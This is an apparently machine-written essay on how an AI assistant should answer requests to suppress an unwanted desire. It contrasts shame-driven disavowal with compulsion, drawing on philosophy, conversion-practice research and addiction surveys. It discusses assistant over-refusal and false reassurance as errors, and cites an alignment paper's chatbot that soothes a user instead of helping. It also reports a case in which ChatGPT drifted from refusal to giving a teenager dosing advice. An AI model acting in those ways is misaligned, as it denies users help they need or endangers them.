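# When an AI assistant is asked to help suppress a desire: the costs of mistaking shame for compulsion, and compulsion for shame

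## The request to stop wanting something, and two ways to misjudge it

People ask AI assistants for help getting rid of desires they don't want, such as a craving for cigarettes or an attraction to a colleague. A desire that someone has but says they don't want is a *disavowed desire*. Some disavowed desires do real damage, and the person has tried and failed to get rid of them. Others are harmless, and the pain comes from shame about having them. An assistant that mistakes one for the other can hurt the person who asked for help.

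Two users might each end a message to an AI assistant with almost the same words, "help me stop wanting this, I hate it." One is a gay man whose family and church taught him to be ashamed of his attraction to men. The other is a gambler who has lost his savings on sports betting and has promised his wife several times to stop. Most readers who know what "this" stands for will feel that the two men need different answers. The hard part is explaining why in terms that also apply when knowing the object of the desire does much less to settle the answer, as with a wish to stop watching pornography or to stop eating at night.

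### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) is the standard philosophical treatment of such conflicts. A first-order desire is a desire to do or not to do something, such as placing a bet. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Since people have many desires they never act on, Frankfurt reserves the word "will" for the desire that moves a person all the way to action. Wanting to have a desire is therefore different from wanting that desire to be one's will, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. In his example, a physician who treats drug addicts would like to feel their craving in order to understand them better, but does not want to act on it and might prudently arrange things so that he could not.

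Frankfurt's unwilling addict hates his addiction, tries everything he can think of to overcome it, and takes the drug every time. He wants both to take it and to refrain, and he has a second-order volition that the desire to refrain should win. By taking that side, he makes the desire to refrain more truly his own and withdraws from the other, so he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own moves him to take the drug. Frankfurt contrasts him with a willing addict, who has the same physical condition and craving but is delighted with his condition. On this account, the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will because he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him.

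This suggests a simple rule, that an assistant should find out which desire the person endorses and serve that one. Frankfurt, whose theory was about persons and free will, did not propose this rule. It is attractive because it respects the gambler's authority over his own life and gives him the help he asks for. But it goes wrong for the gay man, who wishes he were not attracted to men and sides with that wish. If endorsement is all that counts, the assistant should help him suppress the attraction just as it should help the gambler stop betting.

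The theory does not rule out that result. Several accounts define self-government as harmony between a person's motives and their higher-order attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that on a strict version of these accounts, neither the origin nor the content of the higher-order attitudes matters. Frankfurt concedes in a footnote that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously and irresponsibly, and that these volitions need not have any basis.

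### Where the second-order desire comes from

Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order volitions are themselves simply desires, so bringing them into a conflict adds more competing desires without giving any of them special authority. He also described attitudes that rest on upbringing alone. A person brought up to believe that divorce is always wrong may keep the aversion while seeing no justification for staying married. Such attitudes often come in moral language, and acting against them produces guilt, but neither shows that the person actually holds the value. When a user tells an assistant "I hate it," the assistant has this same kind of evidence.

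In lecture notes on Frankfurt, an instructor at Pomona College asks for an example of someone who wishes a first-order desire away but would be freer acting on that desire than on the wish. The gay man is a plausible answer. The philosopher Scanlon helps explain why. He observes that a desire may be truly part of a person because of its role in their life or its relation to their other desires, whether or not they freely adopted it. The man did not choose his attraction, but it bears on whom he could love and live with. The gambler's urge to bet, by contrast, conflicts with most of the other things he wants.

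Philosophers who write about oppression have studied how people come to reject parts of themselves, mainly in women. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* gives Paul Benson's example of an eighteen-year-old student who does well and has many friends, but regularly feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". She has absorbed a standard that ties worth to appearance, and she may well endorse it on reflection. If so, her endorsement reflects the pressure on her at least as much as her own view.

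The gay man's request takes the same form. *Stigma-induced disavowal* is the rejection of one's own desire because of shame or other people's disapproval, not because of harm the desire does. A rough way to check for it is to imagine that nobody disapproves. *Sexual identity or religious freedom*, an article on conversion therapy, applies this idea to sexual orientation and suggests that without prejudice against non-heterosexual people, the option of changing one's orientation might be largely unnecessary, because there would be no unjust disadvantage to escape. The gambler's savings, by contrast, would still be gone even if nobody disapproved of gambling.

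### What makes a desire compulsive

The gambler has a *compulsion*. In the broad sense that includes addiction, this means repeated behaviour that a person cannot control despite trying and that damages their health, work, money or relationships.

It is easy to overstate how little control people have over an addictive desire. Frankfurt imagined addicts who inevitably succumb, but Burdman points out in *Recalcitrant Desires in Addiction* that people with addictions can generally regulate the circumstances in which they use drugs, and that they typically abstain when they face the right incentives. Studies that measure craving also don't often report scores near the top of the scale. Burdman thinks these desires are distinctive because they are recalcitrant, meaning that the things that normally weaken a desire fail to weaken them. His opening case is from Buenos Aires, where nearly a hundred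 people used cocaine containing traces of a far more dangerous drug in February 2022, and twenty-four died. Three of the survivors were back in hospital the day after their discharge, having used leftovers of the same batch. Burdman assumes the three were addicted, though he has no personal records to confirm it. If so, their desire outlasted an experience that would put most people off for good. A desire like that keeps coming back over months and years, which wears down a person's ability to act on the reasons against it.

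So control is reduced rather than absent. If nobody could ever resist the urge, an assistant's practical help would be pointless.

But recalcitrance alone does not show that a desire is compulsive. Burdman's example of an ordinary desire is Emilio, who loved hunting as a boy, came to object to it as an adult, and found that the wish to hunt faded. The gay man's attraction may survive years of self-reproach without fading, but that is no evidence of damage or of behaviour he has lost control over. Harm alone is not sufficient either, because people also harm themselves by choice. Heyman (2017) criticizes Nora Volkow and Alan Leshner, two prominent advocates of the view that addicts lose the power to choose, for giving no testable definition of involuntary behaviour. Volkow's evidence was a story about her grandfather, who kept drinking though painfully aware of the harm to himself and his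 family. Heyman objects that this treats self-destruction as proof of a lost will. The definition therefore needs both the damage and the failed attempts at control.

### The two errors

With both cases defined, an assistant's judgement can go right or wrong in four ways.

| What is true of the user | Assistant assumes a compulsion | Assistant assumes stigma-induced disavowal |
|---|---|---|
| **Stigma-induced disavowal of a harmless desire** | *Mistaken suppression*: helps the person fight a desire that does no harm | Correct: addresses the shame and leaves the desire alone |
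| **Compulsion** | Correct: gives practical help with the behaviour | *Mistaken refusal*: refuses, deflects or merely reassures |

*Mistaken suppression* is the error of helping someone suppress a harmless desire as if it were a compulsion. The assistant might give the gay man a list of triggers to avoid and a log for counting days without "slipping", which would come close to conversion practices, the attempts to change or suppress a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. *Mistaken refusal* is the error of refusing, deflecting or merely reassuring someone who has a real compulsion. An assistant that warmly tells the gambler there is nothing wrong with enjoying a bet, and that he should be kinder to himself, has in effect refused to help him. The two errors may not be equally harmful, and a table with numbers in its cells could be used to compare them.

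Both errors resemble problems studied in research on how AI systems should handle changing preferences. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions as a cognitive state that can shift during the interaction. Each state has its own reward function, so the same action can score well in one state and badly in another. Suppose a developer trains a therapy chatbot to maximize total reward as the user's initial state would score it. If a user named Charlie at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot can be expected to encourage them, even if Charlie would have come to question them later. If Charlie at first endorses self-contempt instead, the result is mistaken suppression.

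Training for later satisfaction can fail in the opposite direction. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits, so she ends up content but eating badly. The example doesn't present her eating as a compulsion, but the same mechanism would fail the gambler.

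Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single course of action is best under the reward function of every state the person could reach. The gay man's situation is ambiguous in this sense if his ashamed self would rate suppression highly and a later, accepting self would regret it. The gambler's is too, if in the morning he wants to be stopped and at night he wants to bet. In the paper's examples, changing the story but not the mathematics can reverse one's sense of which state deserves trust. Carroll and colleagues infer that the right objective may sometimes be impossible to identify from the formal structure alone. They found that each of the eight candidate objectives they compared either risked undesirable influence on the person or was so cautious that it favoured doing nothing in many settings. Frankfurt's hierarchy has the same limit. It accurately describes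 the conflict inside each man but doesn't capture how the two men differ in where the wish came from and what the desire does.

### What a request can contain

"Help me stop wanting this" can contain three different requests, and an assistant that hears only one of them will answer badly.

A person who asks to stop wanting something may be asking to control their behaviour or to remove the desire itself. The gambler wants not to place the next bet. In Frankfurt's vocabulary this is a second-order volition: he wants the urge not to make him bet, and he could achieve that while still feeling the urge every Saturday. Removing the desire, so that the urge no longer arises, is a considerably larger request, and the gambler may not need it in order to keep his wages. The gay man may be asking only for this removal, since he may never have acted on his attraction and may have no behaviour to control.

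A user may also want the assistant to agree that the desire is a disorder. An assistant that agrees adopts a *pathologizing framing*, which describes a desire as an illness, a defect or an addiction. Users often build this framing into the question ("how do I cure this?"), and an assistant can accept it without noticing by answering in the same terms.

An assistant can respond to each part of the request separately. It can help someone delay a purchase without promising that the wish to buy will disappear or calling the person a shopping addict. It can also decline to call an attraction sick while taking the person's distress seriously. If the assistant treats the request as a whole, it must grant or refuse all of it, which makes either error more likely.

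### People who do not fit the table

Some people have both shame and a compulsion. A man may be ashamed of wanting other men and also spend his nights and much of his pay on a dating app he has repeatedly failed to give up. He may well describe his attraction and his app use as one problem, though only the app use is harmful. Reassuring him about his sexuality would not address the compulsion, and a plan aimed at "the urges" in general would treat his orientation as part of the problem.

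Others restrain a desire because of religious or ethical beliefs that they hold on reflection. A vegetarian who misses meat is not responding to stigma, and a gay man who chooses celibacy out of considered faith may not be either. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, holds that a choice can be autonomous when it follows religious norms the person "really cares about", even if the choice is to stay in an abusive marriage. She adds that reflection under coercive conditions is less likely than usual to reveal what a person cares about. An assistant therefore cannot infer either shame or settled conviction from religious language alone, since a man who has thought his choice through and a man who is frightened of his father may use the same words.

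### What one message leaves out

Nearly all the tests philosophers propose for telling such people apart require time. Watson identified a person's values with the principles they would state in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment. John Christman's test is whether the person would feel alienated from a desire after reflecting critically on how it developed. Burdman's criterion, recalcitrance, takes months to observe, because it involves a desire that keeps returning despite every reason to drop it.

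A clinician can try to gather such evidence by taking a history, asking what happened the last time the person tried to stop, and seeing them again two weeks later. Clinicians still get it wrong. Benson's objection to Christman is that some people have absorbed a norm so deeply that they would not have resisted it even if they had watched it form, and a careful interview could miss that too. But an assistant usually starts with only one self-report, perhaps typed late on a bad night, and often has no history and no later appointment that could reveal a wrong guess.

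## What happens when an assistant helps suppress a harmless desire

Suppose the assistant mistakes the gay man's attraction for a compulsion and suggests that he avoid the men he is drawn to, set himself strict rules and push the thoughts away. There is little direct evidence about people who take such advice from an assistant, but much more about people who got it elsewhere or thought of it themselves, because these are ordinary methods of conversion practices. Lefevor, Rosik and colleagues (2026), in *A Preregistered, Prospective, Longitudinal Examination of the Impact of Self-Initiated Sexual Orientation*, list all three among the things people do to change their orientation, along with prayer, group therapy and describing the attraction as an addiction. They also note that most such efforts involve no therapist, so a man working alone from a list of triggers is close to the typical case.

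If helping to suppress a harmless desire does harm, it probably does so in steps. The helper agrees that the desire is a problem, and the technique then fails to remove it. The man concludes that he did not try hard enough, so he grows more ashamed and hides more. He also puts off things that might have helped, such as a relationship or friends who know about the desire. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

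### Agreeing that the desire is the problem

The American Psychological Association's *Appropriate Therapeutic Responses to Sexual Orientation* (2009) is still the standard review of the older research. Its task force examined 55 studies from 1960 to 2007, along with interviews and clinical reports. Some people in that literature had gone to a therapist confused and unhappy about their orientation because of conflicts with family or culture. They had not asked to change, but the therapist offered change as the solution. Others recalled hearing false or demeaning things about gay people's lives. In these cases the therapist introduced or reinforced the idea that the person's orientation was a disorder.

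A man who asks an assistant to help him suppress a desire already sees it as a problem, and it is hard to say how much the assistant's agreement adds to that belief. In the study by Lefevor and colleagues, people who were trying to change their sexual orientation scored 3.69 on a six-point scale of wishing to be exclusively heterosexual, against 2.02 for everyone else. The gap is large, but the wish may well have come before the effort to change. Two years later most of the group had stopped trying, and their average was still 3.36.

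### Whether the desire goes away

The American Psychological Association task force found few reliable studies of whether treatment works. The best experiments date from 1969 to 1978 and mostly tested aversive treatments, which pair same-sex attraction with something unpleasant. Only one, from 1974, compared men who received a treatment with men who did not. The treated men had sex with women more often afterwards, but with men as often as before. Across the rigorous early studies, lasting change was uncommon, although some participants became less aroused by sexual stimuli of any kind. The task force drew no conclusion about whether newer, gentler methods work, because nobody had tested them properly.

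Lefevor and colleagues filled part of that gap by surveying 315 sexual-minority adults who belonged, or had once belonged, to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, in 2022 and again in 2024. The team deliberately included conservatives and liberals, religious and nonreligious researchers, and people with different views on change efforts, and it registered its plans in advance. Both times, the researchers asked participants how strongly they were attracted to men and to women. Earlier researchers had often asked people whether they had changed, which encourages hopeful answers. Forty-three participants were trying to change or had stopped within the past year. Over the two years, their same-sex attraction rose by an average of 0.04 points on a seven-point scale, while everyone else's fell by an average of 0.03. The difference between the groups was not significant, nor were the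 differences in attraction to the other sex and sexual behaviour.

Forty-three people is a small group, and only 57 percent of the original sample returned for the second survey. The study could have missed a rare success, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that change efforts usually work.

Some people report that their sexual orientation changed. The best-known study is by Robert Spitzer, an American psychiatrist who interviewed 200 people by telephone and published the results in 2003. He accepted only people who already said they had changed, and most described a shift from mainly homosexual to mainly heterosexual. In 2012 he published a letter saying he had no way to judge whether their accounts were accurate. He apologized to gay people who had spent time and energy on therapy to change their orientation because they believed he had shown that it worked.

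More recent studies of reported change have the same weakness. *What Sexual Orientation Change Efforts Change* (Sullins, 2024) found that 32 percent of 72 men who had completed change efforts reported a shift from general homosexual to general heterosexual attraction. But this was a convenience sample of extremely religious men describing their own past. *Sex Differences in Reported Effectiveness and Psychosocial Effects of Therapy-Assisted Sexual Orientation* (Sullins, 2026) included 183 participants who all reported some change in orientation, so it cannot show how often people try and fail.

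The task force explains these reports by saying that people can change their *sexual orientation identity*, meaning what they call themselves and which groups they belong to, while their attractions stay the same. Some of Spitzer's respondents concluded that they had changed their orientation although they still felt attracted to their own sex. A man can also stop having sex with men. An assistant could honestly tell a user that such changes in identity and behavior happen, but it has no good grounds for telling him that the attraction will go away.

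### Thought suppression and the white bear

A popular explanation for such failures is that pushing a thought away brings it back. The idea comes from a 1987 experiment in which the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues told participants not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they did. When the participants were later free to think of the bear, they thought about it more than people who had never suppressed it. Psychologists call this the *rebound effect*. Wegner theorized that suppression combines an effortful search for distractions with effortless monitoring for the forbidden thought, and that the monitoring keeps the thought easy to recall, so it returns when the effort stops.

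The evidence for the rebound effect has weakened. An early meta-analysis, *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (2001), found a small to moderate effect. In *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020) pooled 31 studies and found a difference between group averages of 0.19 standard deviations (d = 0.19), which is small by convention. After they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, they could no longer distinguish it from zero, although they caution that the correction is imprecise when studies vary this much. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, adds that the effect was reversed in 46 percent of the comparisons in that meta-analysis.

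There are also doubts about what the white-bear task measures. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* (2024) points out that the instruction "try not to think" could mean blanking the mind, thinking of a pink elephant or planning dinner, and that these strategies differ in how much effort they take and how well they work.

Another method suggests that suppression can work. Participants learn pairs of words, then see the first word of a pair and try to keep the second out of mind. They later remember those second words less well than words they never had to suppress. Niczyporuk considers this result better replicated than the rebound effect and concludes that healthy people can suppress thoughts. This forgetting was not statistically significant in a meta-analysis of people with clinical or near-clinical symptoms, and suppression appears not to work in people with obsessive-compulsive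 disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder.

Training in suppression may even help. In *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* (2023), participants practised suppressing specific fears, and the fears that had been most intense lost the most vividness. Three months later there was no sign of a rebound.

One part of Wegner's theory has stronger support. When people suppress a thought while doing something demanding, such as memorizing a string of numbers or enduring pain, the thought comes to mind more than it does in people told to concentrate on it. Wang and colleagues estimated this effect at d = 0.34. A man who writes to an assistant late at night, tired and upset, may be closer to that condition than to one without added demands.

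So an assistant should not tell users that suppression always backfires. The case against helping the gay man suppress his attraction does not depend on that claim. A person can successfully dismiss a thought many times and still be attracted to men, because an orientation is a lasting disposition rather than a single thought. None of these experiments involved an attempt to remove an orientation.

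### Self-blame, concealment and delay

One proposed explanation of the rebound effect is that people notice the thought returning despite their efforts and infer that they must want to think about it. Someone who is already ashamed could easily draw a harsher conclusion from the same experience.

Former participants in change efforts describe something like this. In interviews reviewed by the American Psychological Association task force, people blamed their failure to change on weakness, too little effort or faith, or unworthiness in God's eyes. Some said their therapist blamed them too. Participants also described shame, hopelessness, social withdrawal and thoughts of suicide.

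These accounts show that the reaction happens, but not how often. The samples came largely from networks that had a view on the matter. Some participants said instead that trying and failing had allowed them to accept their attraction. Others valued having somewhere to talk and meeting people in the same position. The task force thought they could have got these benefits from a support group that did not promise change.

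Many of those who reported harm felt better at first, and only later experienced or acknowledged the damage. So a user's relief at the end of a conversation is poor evidence that an assistant's advice was good. A developer who judged answers by immediate user ratings could easily miss the harm.

Concealment is easier to measure. Lefevor and colleagues found that people who were trying to change their sexuality were less open about it and had less support from friends, and both differences remained two years later. They were also more depressed, averaging 9.72 on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27 at the start, against 6.93 for the other participants, and 7.83 against 5.85 after two years. The later difference was small to medium (d = 0.39), but by then the test of all the health measures together was no longer significant.

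That finding needs some care. Both groups became less depressed, and the gap between them narrowed from 2.8 points to 2.0. Because the study did not measure depression before the efforts began, it cannot show whether trying to change made people depressed or whether unhappier people were more likely to try. The comparison group also makes lasting harm hard to detect. About three quarters of all participants had tried to change at some point, which suggests that roughly seven in ten of the people "not trying" had tried earlier.

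The evidence for the last step, delay, depends less on correlations. Change efforts often involve avoiding other gay people, so following the advice leads almost directly to losing possible friends and partners. Clinicians quoted by the task force say that clients who begin same-sex relationships later in life, after years of change efforts, find it harder to develop an identity as gay or bisexual. Spitzer's participants had spent an average of 4.7 years on such efforts.

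### Conversion practices and suicide

The most alarming findings concern suicide attempts. In a 2020 study, Caitlin Ryan and colleagues asked 245 people aged 21 to 25 about their adolescence. Among those whose parents had not tried to change their sexual orientation, 22 percent had attempted suicide. The figure was 48 percent among those whose parents had tried, and 63 percent among those whose parents had also sent them to a therapist or religious leader.

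Amy Green and colleagues at the Trevor Project, an American suicide prevention organization for LGBTQ young people, published a much larger study the same year. They surveyed more than 25,000 people aged 13 to 24 online, and about 4 percent reported undergoing conversion efforts. That group had more than twice the odds of having attempted suicide in the past year compared with the other respondents.

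Both of those studies recruited volunteers. *Sexual Orientation Change Efforts, Adverse Childhood Experiences, and Suicide Ideation and Attempt* (Blosnich, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) used a better sample from the Generations study, which found 1,518 lesbian, gay and bisexual adults through random telephone calls across the United States. About 7 percent had received treatment from someone who tried to change their orientation. After adjustment for childhood adversity such as abuse, this group had about twice the odds of ever having considered suicide, 75 percent higher odds of having planned it and 88 percent higher odds of an attempt causing minor injury. Odds overstate the difference in risk when an outcome is common. If 20 in 100 people who hadn't received this treatment had made such an attempt, 88 percent higher odds would mean about 32 in 100 among those who had.

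Transgender people show a similar pattern. *Transporting the Burden of Justification*, a paper on the ethics of transgender conversion practices, reports a comparison of 3,869 trans adults who recalled such practices with 15,882 who did not. Those who recalled them had 127 percent higher odds of ever having attempted suicide and 59 percent higher odds of having done so in the last year.

Each of these surveys questioned people only once, about their past. Parents who send a son to be changed have usually rejected him in other ways too, and Ryan's comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Parents may also seek help because a child is already in distress. Adjusting for childhood abuse addresses only part of this problem.

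### The dispute over timing

D. Paul Sullins, a sociologist at the Catholic University of America and the Ruth Institute, has made the argument about timing most forcefully. He reanalysed the Generations data and argued that much of the suicidality preceded the change efforts, which therefore could not have caused it. His second paper, *Absence of Behavioral Harm Following Non-efficacious Sexual Orientation Change Efforts* (2022), compared people's present condition. It found that those who had been through change efforts were no worse off than the rest on self-harm, substance abuse and suicidality, with risk ratios between 0.97 and 1.02, although they had suffered more discrimination and childhood adversity. He concluded that harm is not a ground for banning change efforts. The argument matters legally because US courts have had to consider such bans in cases like *Chiles v. Salazar*.

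Blosnich, Coulter and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting a False Research Narrative*, replied that the first reanalysis had a "fatal flaw" because the Generations survey recorded how old people were when they last underwent a change effort, but not when they began. Meyer and Blosnich (2022), in *Absence of behavioral harm following non-efficacious sexual orientation change efforts*, give the example of someone who attempts suicide at 17 and reports a last exposure at 19. Sullins's method counts the attempt as coming first, but the person may have started change efforts at 16, before the attempt. Sullins had written that change efforts usually last less than a year, but one study found an average of three episodes per person, each lasting between a week and four and a half years.

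Meyer and Blosnich make two further objections. Sullins's second paper counted only suicidality in the past year, but participants were last exposed to change efforts at about 18 on average and answered the survey at about 33. He also adjusted for psychological distress. If change efforts lead to suicide by causing distress, that adjustment removes the effect he was looking for.

The reply is partly convincing, because Sullins cannot show that the suicide attempts came first. But without the starting age, Blosnich and colleagues cannot show that they came afterwards, and Meyer and Blosnich accept that the criticism about timing is valid. The objection about distress also applies only to Sullins's adjusted models, and he found no difference in a simple comparison of the two groups either. That comparison is imprecise because it includes only around a hundred exposed people, and no survey can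 include those who died. Still, the result counts against the idea that most people who go through change efforts are badly damaged for decades.

Sullins also notes that the Generations survey reached only people who still identified as lesbian, gay or bisexual, so it missed anyone who no longer did. This is reasonable, and his own samples of people reporting change have the reverse problem.

### What survives the doubts

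The finding that holds up best is that change efforts rarely change attraction, and this finding does not depend on how distressed people were beforehand. Lefevor and colleagues measured attraction twice and found no sign that change efforts had shifted it over two years. Their result agrees with the better early experiments, although their participants had begun trying to change before the first survey. They also cite two earlier studies that followed people over time. In one, by Jones and Yarhouse (2011), some participants did report change, but they appear to have been a minority, and the study had no comparison group.

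We can also be fairly certain that some people are harmed. In the early aversion experiments, researchers recorded bad effects during treatment rather than years later. Of 46 men in a 1973 study, one lost all sexual feeling and dropped out, two became severely depressed and four had milder depression. A 1969 study reported harmful effects in half of its 16 participants. Few of today's users would go through anything like this, so these cases are better evidence about medical history than about the risk from an assistant's advice.

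It remains uncertain how much conversion practices raise the risk of suicide. Lefevor and colleagues found no difference in suicidality between people trying to change and the rest, at either date. The American Psychological Association task force wrote in 2009 that it could not say how likely harm was, and the later surveys have not really settled the question. The practices may well raise the risk, especially for adolescents whose parents force them to try to change, but the 88 percent figure does not isolate the effect of the practice itself.

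Even with this uncertainty, suppression is a poor choice for the gay man, because he would be accepting an unknown risk, and probably years of delay, for a change that is unlikely to come.

### The same mistake in the diagnostic manuals

Long before AI assistants existed, doctors made the mistake of trying to suppress harmless desires. *Conversion practices in Aotearoa New Zealand* lists hypnosis, psychoanalysis, aversion therapy, electroconvulsive therapy, castration and lobotomy among the methods once used to try to change sexual orientation. The American Psychiatric Association voted to remove homosexuality from its diagnostic manual in 1973, but milder forms of the mistake continued.

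The third edition of the manual, published in 1980, included a diagnosis called *ego-dystonic homosexuality*. "Ego-dystonic" means at odds with what a person wants for themselves. The diagnosis applied to people who had a sustained pattern of homosexual arousal, said it was unwanted and distressing, and wanted heterosexual relationships but found them hard to start or keep. Under that definition, someone content with the same attraction had no disorder. Spitzer, who later interviewed people who said they had changed, led the work on the edition.

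The compromise made a desire an illness if the patient disavowed it, so a man whose family had taught him to be ashamed qualified for a diagnosis because of that shame. It looked respectful because it left the judgement to the patient. People unhappy about being heterosexual had no matching diagnosis.

The association dropped the category in 1987. The revised manual observed that almost all gay people in the United States first go through a phase in which their homosexuality is ego-dystonic. The figures from Lefevor and colleagues fit that description, at least for people raised in a conservative church. About 75 percent had tried to change at some time, but only 14 percent were trying or had recently stopped in 2022, and 5 percent were in that group in both surveys. Lefevor and colleagues suggest that trying to change is a typical stage for such people, though not a necessary or helpful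 one. A clinician who diagnosed this phase as a disorder would often have been treating something that passes for most patients.

The tenth edition of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases included "egodystonic sexual orientation", a category for people who wished their orientation were different and might seek treatment to change it. The eleventh edition, which came into effect in 2022, has no such category.

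An assistant that judges a desire only by whether the user wants it is applying roughly the 1980 rule. That rule appealed to careful psychiatrists, and would appeal to a developer, because it seems to avoid imposing anyone else's values.

### Milder desires

Most harmless desires that people reject matter less to their lives than sexual orientation does, so the research on conversion practices only partly applies to them.

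Masturbation is probably the most common case. Here too, doctors once treated a harmless habit as a disease, blaming it in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries for insanity and other illnesses. But someone who gives it up does not lose the chance of a partner, and many people can stop for a while. The step that applies most closely here is self-blame. Someone who resolves never to masturbate again will probably lapse, and if an assistant has called the habit an addiction, he can easily take the lapse as evidence that he is an addict.

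Consensual kink, such as an interest in bondage between adults, is closer to orientation, because it can last for life and affect whom a person is happy with. The current diagnostic manuals handle it better than the 1980 manual handled homosexuality. Distress about an unusual sexual interest that involves only consenting adults can count towards a diagnosis, but not if it comes only from other people's rejection or the fear of it. This is close to the distinction between disowning a desire because of stigma and having a real problem. There is much less research on what happens to people who try to suppress a kink, so any estimate of the harm has to rely on the analogy with orientation.

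Suppressing autistic people's self-soothing movements, such as rocking or hand-flapping, can do harm even when it succeeds. In a study published in 2019, Steven Kapp and colleagues asked 32 autistic adults about these movements. Many said that the movements helped them cope with strong emotions or too much noise and light, and they objected to treatment meant to eliminate them. An autistic user might ask an assistant for help to stop rocking at work because colleagues stare. A plan to stop might well succeed, at least in public, but he would lose something that calms him. The gay man, by contrast, is harmed mostly because the attempt fails. Movements that cause injury, such as head-banging, are different because the person has a reason to stop that does not depend on what colleagues think.

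### From months of therapy to one conversation

People in the conversion studies often spent years trying to change, many under pressure from parents or a church. An assistant cannot expel the man from his congregation, and he can end the conversation. Applying the suicide figures to a single bad answer would therefore greatly exaggerate the harm it is likely to do.

Still, this research is closer to the assistant's case than it first appears. Lefevor and colleagues counted any attempt to reduce, change or eliminate same-sex attraction, including private use of "avoidance, denial, self-control", and did not record whether a professional was involved. An assistant can start that kind of effort in one reply, and the man can continue it for months without writing again. He can also come back every night for encouragement, which no therapist would provide. Researchers have begun testing how chatbots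 respond to prompts about "unwanted same-sex attraction", but testing replies cannot show what users do afterwards.

The effect of one answer probably depends on what else the man hears. If he has supportive friends, he may ignore the answer. If he has told nobody else, the assistant's reply may be the only outside opinion he gets, and a list of triggers to avoid would confirm what his family already told him.

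## What happens when an assistant withholds help from someone with a compulsion

Suppose the gambler writes to the assistant on a Saturday night, an hour after losing his wages, and asks for help to stop. The assistant could mistakenly refuse him in three ways. It could decline to discuss gambling problems at all (flat refusal), give him a helpline number and end the conversation (bare referral), or merely reassure him (false reassurance).

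All of them can do harm in much the same way. People rarely tell anyone about a compulsion, and the moment when this man was willing to talk passes. He concludes that nobody can help, or that he doesn't deserve help. He puts off treatment, perhaps for years, and goes on losing money. There is little direct evidence about what users do after an assistant turns them away, so any estimate of the harm has to rely on studies of people who go without treatment and on trials of brief help.

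### Refusal, referral and reassurance

Refusing to help doesn't stop the behaviour, though a developer might prefer flat refusal because bad advice about addiction can be dangerous. Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?* describes Sam Nelson, an 18-year-old Californian who asked ChatGPT in 2023 how much of a drug would get him high without an overdose. ChatGPT declined and suggested that he talk to a health professional. He kept coming back over the next 18 months, and ChatGPT went from refusing to giving him dosing advice and then encouraging him. He died of an overdose in May 2025, shortly after agreeing on a treatment plan at a clinic. This is not a clear case of mistaken refusal, because Nelson was asking how to use a drug rather than how to stop, and the later encouragement was clearly worse than the first answer. Still, the refusal and the suggestion to see someone did not keep him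 from using drugs or asking again.

A referral number is useful because many people don't know where to get treatment, but giving only the number is a mistake. To use it, the man has to work up his courage a second time and explain himself to a stranger, possibly not until Monday, when the line opens. An assistant can give him the number and also help him block the betting app before he goes to bed.

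An assistant that has learned to avoid shaming people is most likely to err by giving false reassurance. Reassurance is close to the right answer for the gay man, but for the gambler it may well be the most harmful of the three errors. It gives him a reason to stop looking for help, whereas after a refusal he would still know that he has a problem. He may also be glad to believe it. People with gambling problems already tend to deny or play down their difficulties, according to *Feasibility, Acceptance, and Safety of Metacognitive Training for Problem and Pathological Gamblers*, a pilot study of a group treatment.

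### How many people go without treatment

The best current figures come from the United States, where SAMHSA, the federal agency for addiction and mental health services, surveys the population every year. Only 16 percent of people who needed treatment for alcohol or drug use had received any in the past year, according to SAMHSA's *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health* (2026). That is 7.6 million of 47.2 million people, according to Addiction Policy Forum's *2025 National Survey Shows Declines in Substance Use Disorders*. The 16 percent is not comparable with figures from earlier years because SAMHSA changed its questions about treatment during 2024 (SAMHSA, *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases*).

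Counting other kinds of help makes little difference. Partnership to End Addiction, an American nonprofit, says in its summary of the same survey that 86.4 percent of people with a substance use disorder had no treatment or other help, such as a support group or a recovery coach.

These numbers somewhat overstate the unmet need. The survey counts nearly everyone who meets the diagnostic criteria as needing treatment, but more than half of those with a disorder had a mild one and only 22.5 percent had a severe one. Of the adults who thought they had ever had a problem with alcohol or drugs, 73 percent considered themselves recovered or in recovery, though this figure leaves out people who had died. Far more people describe themselves this way than receive treatment in any one year, so some of them probably managed without it.

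Treatment for gambling is about as rare. *Treatment seeking for gambling disorder in nationwide register data*, a Swedish study, cites a meta-analysis in which around 20 percent of people with a gambling problem worldwide had sought treatment. *Anticipated Motives for Gambling Treatment in Adults from the U.S* reports lower figures from two large American surveys, in which 7 to 12 percent of people who had ever had gambling disorder had received treatment or attended a self-help group.

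### Why people do not ask

Of the roughly 37 million American adults with an untreated substance use disorder in 2025, 34.9 million had neither sought treatment nor thought they should get it. The other two million or so felt they needed treatment but didn't get it.

SAMHSA asked those two million for their reasons, and they could give more than one. The most common, given by 82.5 percent, was that they thought they should be able to handle their drinking or drug use on their own. About 68 percent were not ready to stop or cut back, and 54 percent did not have enough time. About 41 percent worried about what people would think or say. Almost as many did not know how or where to get treatment, and 39 percent thought it would cost too much. Just over a third feared that something bad would happen if people found out, such as losing a job, a home or their children.

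These two million people are a small and unusual part of the untreated population, so the percentages don't explain why the other 35 million go without treatment. But someone who asks an assistant for help to stop has, like the two million, already recognized a problem. Their answers are therefore more relevant for estimating how much a refusal would harm such a user.
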